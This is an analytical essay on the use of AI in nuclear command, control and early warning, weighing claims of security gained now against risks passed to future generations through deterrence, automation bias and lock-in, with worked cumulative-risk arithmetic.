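# Future generations and decisions about military and nuclear AI

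## What is being decided, and how it reaches people not yet born

Nuclear-armed states are deciding how much to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that warn them of attack and transmit their orders, and in the cyber and information operations around those systems. The people making these decisions expect to be safer as a result, but some of those who will live with the consequences are in future generations, meaning people not yet born, including those whose lives will not overlap with ours. Philosophers have written about nuclear weapons and future generations since the 1980s, but little of that work deals with AI.

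Nuclear deterrence means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the other side believes that the weapons would survive a first strike, that somebody would give the order to use them, and that the order would get through. At all other times, the same weapons must stay where they are, even when a sensor fails. American planners call these two requirements the always/never rule. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, divides the rule into positive control (the weapons work whenever the President orders it) and negative control (they never work otherwise). These requirements conflict because making launch faster tends to make a mistaken launch more likely, while an extra lock can jam and block a launch the President has ordered.

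### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect nuclear attack and give nuclear orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). The American system serves as the example here because it is by far the best documented.

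A warning would probably begin with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes. Officers look for agreement between independent kinds of sensor before they treat a signal as an attack, because a fault in one kind is unlikely to show up in another. The polar radars, begun in 1957, relied from the start on automatic processing to filter cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellite systems were detecting missile plumes automatically. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that the United States now uses "classic" AI, software that follows rules its programmers wrote, to combine early-warning data from several command centres.

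Newer methods are still being tested or have only been proposed. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software, which finds patterns in data without explicit rules, to reduce false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes two proposals for NC3, one to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches and the other to scan sensor readings for the odd patterns that a broken instrument produces.

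To judge whether a detected launch is an attack, analysts have to compare the signal with troop movements, intercepted messages and current politics. Agahi doubts that AI systems understand that context. The Pentagon still wants help with the volume of material. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

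Officials then hold a series of scripted telephone conferences. They may have 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental missile, and only a few minutes for a missile from a submarine. In an early conference they assess the warning, in the missile attack conference they confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response, and in a final one they oversee the sending of orders. The President, who alone can order nuclear use, takes part along with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans for and runs the nuclear forces. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans. The President proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from options that planners drew up beforehand or have adapted to the crisis.

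At this point AI is mostly a proposal. It would provide decision support, meaning software that sorts information or suggests options for a human who makes the decision. Hays imagines something like a war game running in near real time, which would model paths of escalation, simulate the adversary's reaction and suggest options that nobody in the room had thought of. The specialists at the Federation's workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. They reasoned that AI helps most where good data exist and people can check the output, and that a nuclear crisis offers little good data and little chance to check.

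If the President orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a short encrypted code and transmits it by several routes at once, including satellites and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and can reach submerged submarines. Here too, the uses of AI are mostly still proposals, such as detecting jamming and rerouting messages around it, or verifying who sent a signal. Work on defending the networks is further along. In a June interview with the magazine War on the Rocks revisiting their earlier work on nuclear AI, the analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) named the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as an area where work on AI continues.

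Crews who receive a launch order check its code against sealed authenticators. Two people must act independently, no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps, and most weapons have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. The locks' designers made the process slow on purpose. An intercontinental missile cannot be recalled after launch. Hays puts strikes without human authorisation or veto in his highest category of risk, along with launch decisions based on opaque models. He puts maintenance schedules and training simulators in his lowest. He reports that most analysts reject any role for AI in launch authority. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to follow the same principle of human control, under which a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

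### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

Official statements give little detail, and almost all are American. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress had already stated in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These are declarations of intent and don't specify which software runs where.

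Outside analysts go further, but they disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3, mostly because they use the word differently. Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, found "no evidence" in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Seven months earlier, participants in the Federation's workshop broadly agreed that AI was already there, in early warning and signals processing. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, dates rule-based techniques in NC3 to the Cold War and warns against comparing them with today's deep learning, in which a model adjusts a vast number of internal settings during training and nobody can easily trace how it reached an answer. The workshop participants were right if the older software counts as AI. If only the newer kind counts, Shanahan's statement fits the public record, but it could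 still be wrong because much of what happens inside NC3 is secret. The participants guessed that the United States was probably exploring machine learning and deep learning for its nuclear forces, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

By 2026, AI had spread more slowly in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than elsewhere in the Pentagon. Hays wrote in January that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In June, Scharre and Depp described nuclear AI as "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In November, Agahi still described early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data. Part of the reason is that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, as workshop participants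 observed.

There is much less evidence about the other nuclear powers than about the United States. Saltini, who worked with specialists from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, found that all five states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support, but that official sources give few details of their plans. A claim that no state is doing something is therefore better supported for the United States than for Russia or China.

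Shanahan called it "all but certain" that AI would shape nuclear decisions indirectly, by entering systems adjacent to NC3 such as intelligence networks and conventional weapons, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing. AI tools are spreading in the US military. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to speed up military AI, and it later counted more than 1.3 million staff who had used its general AI platform, as TechRadar reported in *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

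The incident in that headline comes close to what Shanahan had in mind. CNN reported that American forces prepared in 2026 to intercept a Chinese ship that intelligence had linked to nuclear weapons components, according to The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times, in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, reports that an analyst with a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying information, shortly before the operation, and found the mistake. The account rests on CNN's four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon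 has not commented. If the account is right, no part of NC3 failed, and the false claim about nuclear material reached commanders through an office that no nuclear safeguard covers.

### Two more domains, and what the living stand to gain

In military terms, the cyber domain is computer networks and the data on them, and the cognitive domain is what people perceive, believe and decide. Militaries treat both as things to attack or defend. In an August 2026 speech covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, raised the example of a cyberattack on the communications infrastructure that carries military orders. Ukraine provided an example of an attack in the cognitive domain in 2022, when it used public statements and visible troop movements to advertise an offensive it did not mean to launch. Russia shifted its forces, and the Ukrainians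 attacked in the opposite direction. That deception did not require AI, but Correll is concerned that deepfakes and AI-augmented influence campaigns give states new ways to manipulate the judgment of an adversary's leaders. He is also concerned that AI may speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving leaders less time to decide.

Across all three domains, advocates claim four main benefits for the present. Most official statements put speed first. The Pentagon argues that AI lets commanders decide sooner what to strike and what to move. In nuclear command, advocates hope instead that faster machines will give people longer to think. Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences among more decision-makers. Some participants in the Federation's workshop expected the opposite, that quick analysis would nudge leaders to decide quickly. The group also noted that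 a government can gain decision time without AI, for example by changing its doctrine.

Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Software that spots a faulty sensor would therefore address a known cause of error, but how well it would work in a real crisis is unknown.

The claim that military AI would reduce casualties is about conventional war. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could come to identify legitimate targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, he cited an analysis of cases in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues argue more broadly in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* that decision support could improve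 every step of military decision-making, so choosing not to use it also needs a defence. That seems right, but Work's figure covers human mistakes and doesn't show how often the software would make them. Agahi, writing about AI-generated assessments that nobody has adequately verified, cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

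The last claimed benefit is stronger deterrence. If orders get through jamming and commanders can quickly establish which of their forces survived a first strike, an attacker has less hope of escaping retaliation. This benefit bears most directly on later people, since preventing a war spares them as well, but it is also the hardest to measure. According to the Federation's summary, the central assumptions behind AI in NC3, including shorter processing times and greater stability, have not been tested against alternatives that might do as well with less risk.

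### A good total and a fair share

Even if every one of those benefits is real, the people who gain may still be treating the people who come later unfairly. Intergenerational equity is fairness in how benefits, burdens and risks are shared between people living now and people who will live later. It is different from efficiency. Economists who weigh costs against benefits usually call a policy efficient when the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay that compensation.

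A policy can be efficient without being equitable, as an invented example shows. A new warning system prevents false alarms and so saves an expected 100,000 lives over the next thirty years. It also leaves a hidden weakness in the command network that is expected to kill 60,000 people over the century after that. The policy is efficient because it saves an expected net 40,000 lives. But the people exposed to the weakness are not the ones who got the safety, and they had no vote, no warning and possibly nothing in return. Someone who cares about equity will want to know whether the first group could have had most of the benefit without the weakness, and what compensation it left for the second.

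A fair outcome can also be inefficient. If both generations refused a harmless program that would have prevented false alarms for everybody, they would share the danger evenly and both be worse off. A gap in time between benefit and risk does not by itself prove unfairness, because later people may inherit the benefit too. In the example, some of them exist only because their grandparents survived. The distinction between fairness and efficiency comes from welfare economics and moral philosophy. Applying it to AI in nuclear command extends it, and that extension should not be attributed to NC3 specialists.

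### Three routes to later people

A decision about military AI can affect people not yet born through a catastrophe such as nuclear war. A nuclear war would leave its survivors' children a damaged world, and the workshop participants held that even a small-scale use of nuclear weapons would have massive effects on health and climate. AI could make such a war more or less likely, and larger or smaller. Experiments with language models in simulated crises are one source of evidence on these effects.

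Decisions also reach later people through the systems and practices they inherit, even if no catastrophe happens. Nuclear systems last a long time. Hays describes today's American NC3 as a 1960s-era architecture that was not designed for the threats it now faces. A 25-year-old officer on watch in 2026 is probably using a design older than her parents. The replacements may also last. In July 2025 the US Space Force awarded $2.8 billion for the first two of a new family of nuclear communications satellites, which are due to take over by the 2030s and have an open design that leaves room for AI later. Hays thinks the modernised systems will probably still be running in an era of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for which present designs are wholly unprepared. Later people can also inherit things that benefit them, as today's officers did with the rule that two people must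 act before a launch.

The remaining route is lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty. A government can replace an inherited radar if it finds the money, but a lost skill is harder to recover. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. They also worried that people who rely on machines for years lose the ability to do the work themselves. The participants did not look two generations ahead, but if skills kept eroding for that long, a future government that wanted to take AI out of its warning system might find nobody left who could read the raw data, leaving it with the legal authority to decide but much less capacity to do so.

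These routes can combine. One generation may install a system that the next finds impossible to remove, and the system may then fail during the lifetime of a third. The routes also call for different remedies. Lowering the chance of war does not help recover a lost skill, and a government that preserves every future option may leave people living now more exposed.

The four positions differ on how to weigh all this against safety today. The first is that preventing war and conquest now is the best thing the living can do for those who follow, so security today and fairness to later people mostly call for the same policies. The second, which draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's idea of buck-passing between generations, is that each generation is always tempted to take the safety for itself and leave the risk to people who cannot object. The third is that future people have rights, or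 that the living are trustees with legal and moral duties towards them, and that this limits the risks a state may impose, however large the benefit. The fourth is that a government should add up every expected effect on everyone, whenever they live, and choose the policy with the best total.

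## The case that security now also serves later generations

The argument that security now also serves later generations starts with a government's duty to its living citizens. On this view, a state that cannot protect them from attack has failed at its basic job and is unlikely to leave much to their grandchildren. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, set out a full moral defence of this position in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He returned to the argument in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and found the basic dilemma unchanged. He treats self-defence, including the defence of allies, as a just but limited cause that cannot excuse ideological crusades.

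On this view, deterrence has protected the living by preventing another war between great powers. Nye credits it with contributing to the longest such peace since the modern state system took shape four hundred years ago. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. If the leaders of August 1914 had looked into one and seen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might have held back. Nye thinks the bomb had this effect in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Harvard researchers interviewed participants 25 years later and learned that even a slight prospect of nuclear war had deterred President Kennedy, despite America's massive nuclear superiority. He accepted a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey.

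The long peace since 1945 is real, but nobody can test whether it would have happened without nuclear weapons. In Carnegie Council's 2023 panel discussion *Nuclear Ethics for this Moment*, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticised a chart in the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review. Officials had used it to credit nuclear weapons with a steep fall after 1945 in the share of the world's population killed in wars between states. Sagan cited the analyst Jim Scouras's point that this share falls as the population grows, even if the number of deaths stays the same. Sharon Weiner, also on the panel, suspects that officials rely on deterrence partly because bureaucracies seldom reconsider old choices. Both objections are reasons to distrust official confidence in deterrence, but neither rules out that it helped to prevent a third world war.

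### Peace and freedom as a bequest

Nye argues that the living owe later generations "roughly equal access to important values", and he names life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Liberty and the pursuit of happiness depend on survival, but a generation that gave up its descendants' freedom to secure it would still fail them. The Kirkus review of his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics* quotes his warning that if we make life an absolute value, "we are likely to get that value and little else".

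Nye is less clear about how good a chance of survival the living owe later generations. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), he included "equal chances of survival" in the duty. A year later he wrote that access to the other values depends on "a high chance of survival". Suppose that the annual risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, never changes. Somebody due to be born in 2300 is then less likely to inherit an undamaged world than somebody born in 2030, because there are 270 more years in which the catastrophe could come first. Strictly equal chances would therefore rule out any lasting risk, including the risk from deterrence. A high chance allows some risk, so the later wording fits Nye's conclusion better. The closest he comes to giving a figure is accepting a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war for all time,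 which the physicist Richard Garwin calculated for an annual risk that starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth every year.

Nye thinks this duty permits deterrence because giving it up is also risky. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and nine ideologically diverse states would have to disarm together. A state that disarmed alone could embolden an aggressor. Some Cold War campaigners argued that future generations would be better off living under communism than dying in a nuclear war ("better red than dead"). Nye answers that unilateral disarmament could bring them both communist rule and nuclear war.

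Nye also has to answer the objection that a risk run for long enough becomes a near certainty. Abolitionists compare deterrence to tossing a coin, since ten tosses give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one head. Nye repeats a calculation that a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. (The correct figure is about 87 per cent, because 8,000 years contain only 200 such periods, but the objection does not depend on the difference.) He replies that crises, unlike coin tosses, are not independent of each other. Leaders frightened by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 were more careful in 1963, so a high risk in one year lowered the risk in the next. He concedes that purely accidental war might fit the coin model, but he considers such wars rare and thinks they might stay limited.

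The permission comes with conditions. Nye takes them from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how it is right to fight, which requires a just and proportionate cause, limits on means, and prudence about consequences. He derives five maxims:

1. Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
2. Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. Minimise harm to innocent people.
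4. Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
5. Try to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

Anyone applying these maxims also has to deal with what Nye calls the usability paradox. A weapon deters only if its owner could use it, but one that is too easy to use may start the war it was meant to prevent. Nye's solution is to keep the nuclear part of deterrence as small as will work. In response to North Korea's growing arsenal, for example, he would keep American troops in South Korea and not bring back short-range nuclear weapons. The troops share the danger with their hosts, which makes the American promise to defend South Korea believable. His ten practical steps include stronger conventional forces, measures to reduce the impact of accidents, and arms control talks. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks such steps make a conditional acceptance of deterrence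 easier to defend.

### From deterrence to military AI

Nye does not apply this argument to AI. He mentions AI, along with cyberattacks on command systems, as a source of new risks that governments must understand and reduce, though he also notes that an earlier technology, electronic locks on nuclear weapons, improved control. Someone extending his argument to AI could say that if a credible and well-controlled deterrent protects later generations, so does software that keeps it that way. The officers and analysts who favour military AI argue mainly that it improves security in the present.

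Several American commanders made that argument in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that if the military did not consider AI, "we're going to lose". He wants software to choose the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the forces. He doubts that a human operator could pick the safest route in a war, when signals would be going in a hundred directions and some would be compromised. In November 2024, General Cotton of STRATCOM had said that if a president asked how to carry out a plan, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara gave the common assurance that humans would stay in control.

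Neuman's routing software could make retaliation more certain without requiring anyone to decide faster. The effect of Cotton's two-hour saving is harder to judge. The president could use the time to think, but he might feel that he must choose as soon as the options arrive. Neuman wants a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data and corrupted data might go unnoticed. But he wants AI because operators cannot tell which channels are compromised, and a person who cannot follow the system's work is a weak check on it.

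In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the security scholar Herbert Lin makes a more careful case that AI could strengthen human control over the weapons. His main example is the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which decides who may work with them. Officials have to evaluate these workers continuously for warning signs such as money troubles, drug misuse or security violations. Software could sift the large amount of information this produces and flag items for a person to review. It could also check identities at the entrance to a weapons site, for instance by comparing a person's walk with stored records. These uses would help keep unreliable or unauthorized people away from the weapons, which would benefit people born in fifty years as much as people alive today.

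Lin offers six conditions that make an application less risky:

- Mistakes have small consequences.
- Commercial firms are pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against a known truth.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Safeguards limit the worst failures.

Personnel screening leaves time for review, but there are few known outcomes to test its predictions against, because so few people have ever misused their access to a nuclear weapon. Cotton's options for a president in a crisis meet hardly any of the conditions. Lin himself treats recommending courses of action as a risky use, and he warns that the promise of a human in the loop can mean very little. A president whose only information came from an automated chain, running from the satellites to a confident recommendation, would still technically be in control.

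Alongside Robert Work's statistical argument about Afghanistan, there is a moral argument for using AI to reduce casualties. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that abstaining from AI does not absolve a commander. If a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is available, a commander who knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process accepts harm that he could have avoided. Filler adds that nobody may ethically use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the conditions where they mean to use it, so a simpler weapon may sometimes be the better choice. The argument therefore supports AI only where somebody has shown that it is both more precise and predictable enough. Even then, its connection to later generations is weak. A civilian spared by better targeting may go on to have children, but her survival does little to reduce their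 risk of facing a nuclear war.

Rivalry with authoritarian states links the position more closely to the future. The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019, in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, that adversaries were working towards a situation in which America's only option would be "capitulation to a new geostrategic order". Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they wrote that China and Russia had pulled further ahead in modernising their arsenals and command systems, which gave them more power to coerce the United States. If such an order permanently suppressed free institutions, a form of lock-in, people not yet born would lose the liberty that Nye says they are owed.

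Lowther and McGiffin do not show that the loss would be permanent, and the Soviet case is a reason for caution. In 1986, Nye wrote that there might be changes inside the Soviet Union, and five years later it no longer existed. AI could make an authoritarian order harder to overthrow than that one was, but this needs separate evidence. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that supporters of nuclear weapons tended to fear the Soviets more than nuclear war, while opponents tended to fear nuclear war more. How people react to military AI today probably depends on a similar ranking of fears. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be irreversible will accept dangers that others would refuse. The race itself also adds danger. Filler, who favours some military AI, thinks that fear of falling behind China could push the United States to field systems before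 anybody fully understands their limits.

### Lowther and McGiffin's automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin hold an extreme version of this position, proposing that AI should be able to carry out nuclear retaliation. They argue that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, whereas a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. They also considered having the United States build forces able to absorb a first strike and then reply, strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or put its own missiles close enough to frighten its adversaries into negotiating. They found drawbacks in all three and added the automated system as another option.

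Their later article explains how the system would work. Soon after being elected, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store these choices. In manual mode, the software would speed up the processing of warning data and, once it had detected an attack, show the president the response closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to a stored choice and authorise the response without further human approval. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that he had done so. This would give an enemy less reason to try to win by killing the president.

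Under this proposal, the president decides in advance how to answer a certain kind of attack, but in automatic mode the software judges whether an attack is happening and which kind it is. Lowther and McGiffin are therefore only partly right when they say that AI isn't given the authority to decide because the president has already decided. They were more open about this in their 2019 article, where they wrote that "the system itself would determine the response". The proposal also conflicts with Lin's claim that no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the decision to launch, unless this proposal isn't serious or a choice made months earlier counts as the decision.

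Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged later that year that the reaction was "mostly critical". General Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department, answered at a conference: "No. We do not." Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, quotes him and adds that nobody has real data from a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to train the software on, and that machines are poor at judging an adversary's intentions. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of an American missile attack, distrusted it and correctly reported a computer error. Klare doubts that a machine would hesitate in that way. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides misread each other's preparations and escalate before people can stop them.

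Lowther and McGiffin propose a safeguard against false alarms. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system passed an assessment on, and any disagreement would bring in a human. This would help if one algorithm made a mistake that the others didn't share, but much less with the kind of failure seen in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so somebody had to look outside the data to see the mistake. Lin thinks an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, and several algorithms reading the same false data could easily agree.

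Another writer in War on the Rocks pointed out that a state could use an automated nuclear system for offence as well as defence. Nye does not discuss the proposal, but his ethics give a further reason to reject it. He criticises hawks for favouring launch on warning and delegated authority, which may strengthen deterrence but also provoke the other side. He also believes that submarines can still hide well enough to survive a first strike. If so, a president doesn't have to respond within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin worry that a first strike could kill the leadership and cut its communications. Secure communications and clear rules of succession would reduce that danger while leaving the decision with a person.

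### Whether deterrence can meet its own conditions

Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, replied to Nye's essay in the same journal. In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, she agrees that the living have a duty to preserve both survival and values for later generations. She calls Nye's maxims an excellent framework but argues that deterrence fails every one of them.

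Self-defence is no longer a limited cause, she says, if it could bring famine to countries that had no part in the war. States also cannot avoid treating nuclear weapons as normal, because a credible threat requires them to routinely choose targets, train crews and rehearse launches. They can do little to spare the innocent when fallout may travel hundreds of miles. Officials dismiss steps that would lower the risk in the near term, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, saying they would make the threat less credible. She thinks the same reasoning keeps states dependent on the weapons.

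Rohlfing's points about credibility most weaken the claim that deterrence serves later generations. Nye permits deterrence on the condition that states rely on it less and less, but the need for a credible threat gives every government a reason to delay this. For example, he would like the United States to adopt a policy of no first use, but thinks the time for that was the 1990s, when tensions were lower, and that any change now must depend on the effect on allies. If governments neglect such a policy when tensions are low and find it too dangerous when they are high, they may never adopt it. Still, Rohlfing overstates how much deterrence prevents reductions. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 50,000 at its Cold War peak to about 13,000 while the nuclear powers continued to practise deterrence, and the United States gave up some of its most usable battlefield weapons.

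Rohlfing also argues that deterrence addresses only deliberate attack. A false warning, an accident or a cyber intrusion could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted, and keeping missiles ready to fire makes this more likely. She considers these routes to war as likely as deliberate use, though she gives no figures. If she is right, part of the case for AI could hold even if the case for deterrence failed. That part would cover software that catches a faulty sensor, which would reduce a danger that threats of retaliation can't prevent, but not software that only makes retaliation faster.

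Rohlfing wants to replace deterrence with a system whose failure could not end civilisation or disrupt it for years or centuries. It would combine a ban on nuclear weapons with strict control of the technology that can produce them, and she expects it to take a generation or more to build. She insists that she is asking only for an end to the risk of collapse, not to all risk. But Rendall, a severe critic of deterrence, warns in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007) that nuclear states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict, so a failed attempt at disarmament could make catastrophic war more likely. Under present conditions, he favours reducing the Russian and US arsenals to around 200 warheads each. Rohlfing's system might therefore fall short of her own standard, at least until states could trust it to hold in wartime.

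### Grandchildren, or people centuries away

People who make claims about a country's security usually don't say whose security they mean. Rendall points out that if supporters of deterrence are right, the chance of a war in any decade is small, and people now alive, perhaps even their children and grandchildren, will probably never suffer one. Disarmament might make those people less safe while benefiting people born three hundred years from now.

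Nye once compared deterrence to Russian roulette and said that it makes a great difference whether the pistol has six chambers or a hundred. Rendall agrees, provided one plays only a few times. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, which he thinks plausible for the Cold War, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 50 per cent after 69 years. If the true risk were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would be about 8 per cent over a lifetime of 80 years, 26 per cent over three centuries and 63 per cent over a thousand years. A grandchild might well accept those odds in exchange for protection from invasion, but somebody born in the year 3000 would have good reason to object.

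Nye would reply that the figure need not stay the same, because leaders learn from their crises. This is plausible for the years after 1962, when leaders remembered how frightened they had been, but their successors in 2100 will know the Cuban missile crisis only from books. Rendall adds that newer nuclear powers will have crises of their own, and he doubts that they will be as lucky each time.

Nye also replies that we have no idea what people 8,000 years from now will value or what risks they would accept. That is a good reason not to guess at their tastes, but it doesn't apply to survival, since on Nye's own account every other value depends on it. Also, the people Rendall has in mind will live only three centuries from now.

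If "later generations" means children and grandchildren, the position holds only if the annual risk stays low and deterrence prevents more harm than it threatens. Both conditions are open to dispute, but neither is far-fetched. If it means people living centuries from now, the annual risk must keep falling towards zero, which requires future governments to go on reducing it. The commanders' case for AI mostly concerns keeping the present deterrent working. That benefits distant generations only if it also gives somebody the time and safety to reduce the risk.

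## The case that each generation takes the safety and passes on the risk

In a 2007 paper, Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that nuclear deterrence is unjust because most of the people who would suffer from its failure will never have had its protection. He assumes that targeting enemy civilians is acceptable and that "nuclear optimists" are right to say the weapons make war very unlikely. Critics of nuclear weapons usually dispute one or the other. The best-known optimist, the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, held that leaders avoid risks when they stand to lose whole cities. The peace since 1945 doesn't refute Rendall's argument, because he counts that peace among the benefits the living are taking.

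### How a small risk adds up

Waltz wrote that the risk of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". Rendall replies that this is not low enough if the weapons remain for centuries. Nuclear war, unlike monkeys typing *Hamlet* by chance, is likely enough to worry about over such a long period. In six decades the world had already seen one small and one-sided nuclear war, a crisis in which President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, and several lesser scares. In 1995, for example, Russia activated its "nuclear suitcases", the portable equipment for ordering a launch.

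The arithmetic is short. Write *p* for the annual risk and *n* for the number of years. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 1 − *p*. If *p* never changes, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a stated period, is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk is about 10 per cent after a decade, passes 50 per cent at Rendall's 69 years and reaches 95 per cent after three centuries. He uses 1 per cent as an average for the Cold War, with a higher risk during the Berlin and Cuban crises and probably a lower one by 1989. He says that anyone can only guess at the risk.

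The historical record does little to narrow estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. If the annual risk had been 1 per cent throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since then would be about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would be about 93 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one. It is strong evidence only against much higher estimates, such as 7 per cent a year, at which the chance of lasting this long would be less than half of one per cent.

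Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, described the annual risk more loosely, as closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. That covers a wide range. At one in a thousand, the cumulative risk takes almost 700 years to pass 50 per cent, and at one in ten thousand it takes almost 7,000. Over periods that long, the weapons might well become obsolete before anyone used them. Rendall accepts that this could happen, and he always makes his claim that catastrophe is inevitable conditional on nothing fundamental changing.

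### What Garwin's calculation requires

Richard Garwin's calculation, which Nye uses to defend deterrence, starts from the same 1 per cent but cuts the risk by a fifth every year. The yearly risks of 1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on add up to only 5 per cent, even though the series never ends. The exact chance of at least one war is slightly lower, at 4.9 per cent.

Garwin's arithmetic is as sound as Rendall's. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out the general case. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever comes stays below 100 per cent, whatever the starting risk. If it doesn't fall, that chance approaches 100 per cent. They also found that the rate of decline is especially important. The formula shows why. Cutting a constant risk from 1 per cent to half a per cent only moves the even-odds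 point from 69 years to 139, while even a slow decline that never stops puts a ceiling on the total:

| Yearly fall in the risk, starting from 1 per cent | Chance of at least one nuclear war, ever |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent (Garwin's figure) | 4.9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent |
| No fall | approaches 100 per cent |

Avenhaus and colleagues also considered reductions that fade, the case that matters most for Nye's argument that leaders learn from their crises. Suppose a frightening crisis leads governments to cut the risk by 20 per cent in the first year, but each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before. The annual risk then levels off at about 0.12 per cent, and the cumulative risk again slowly approaches certainty.

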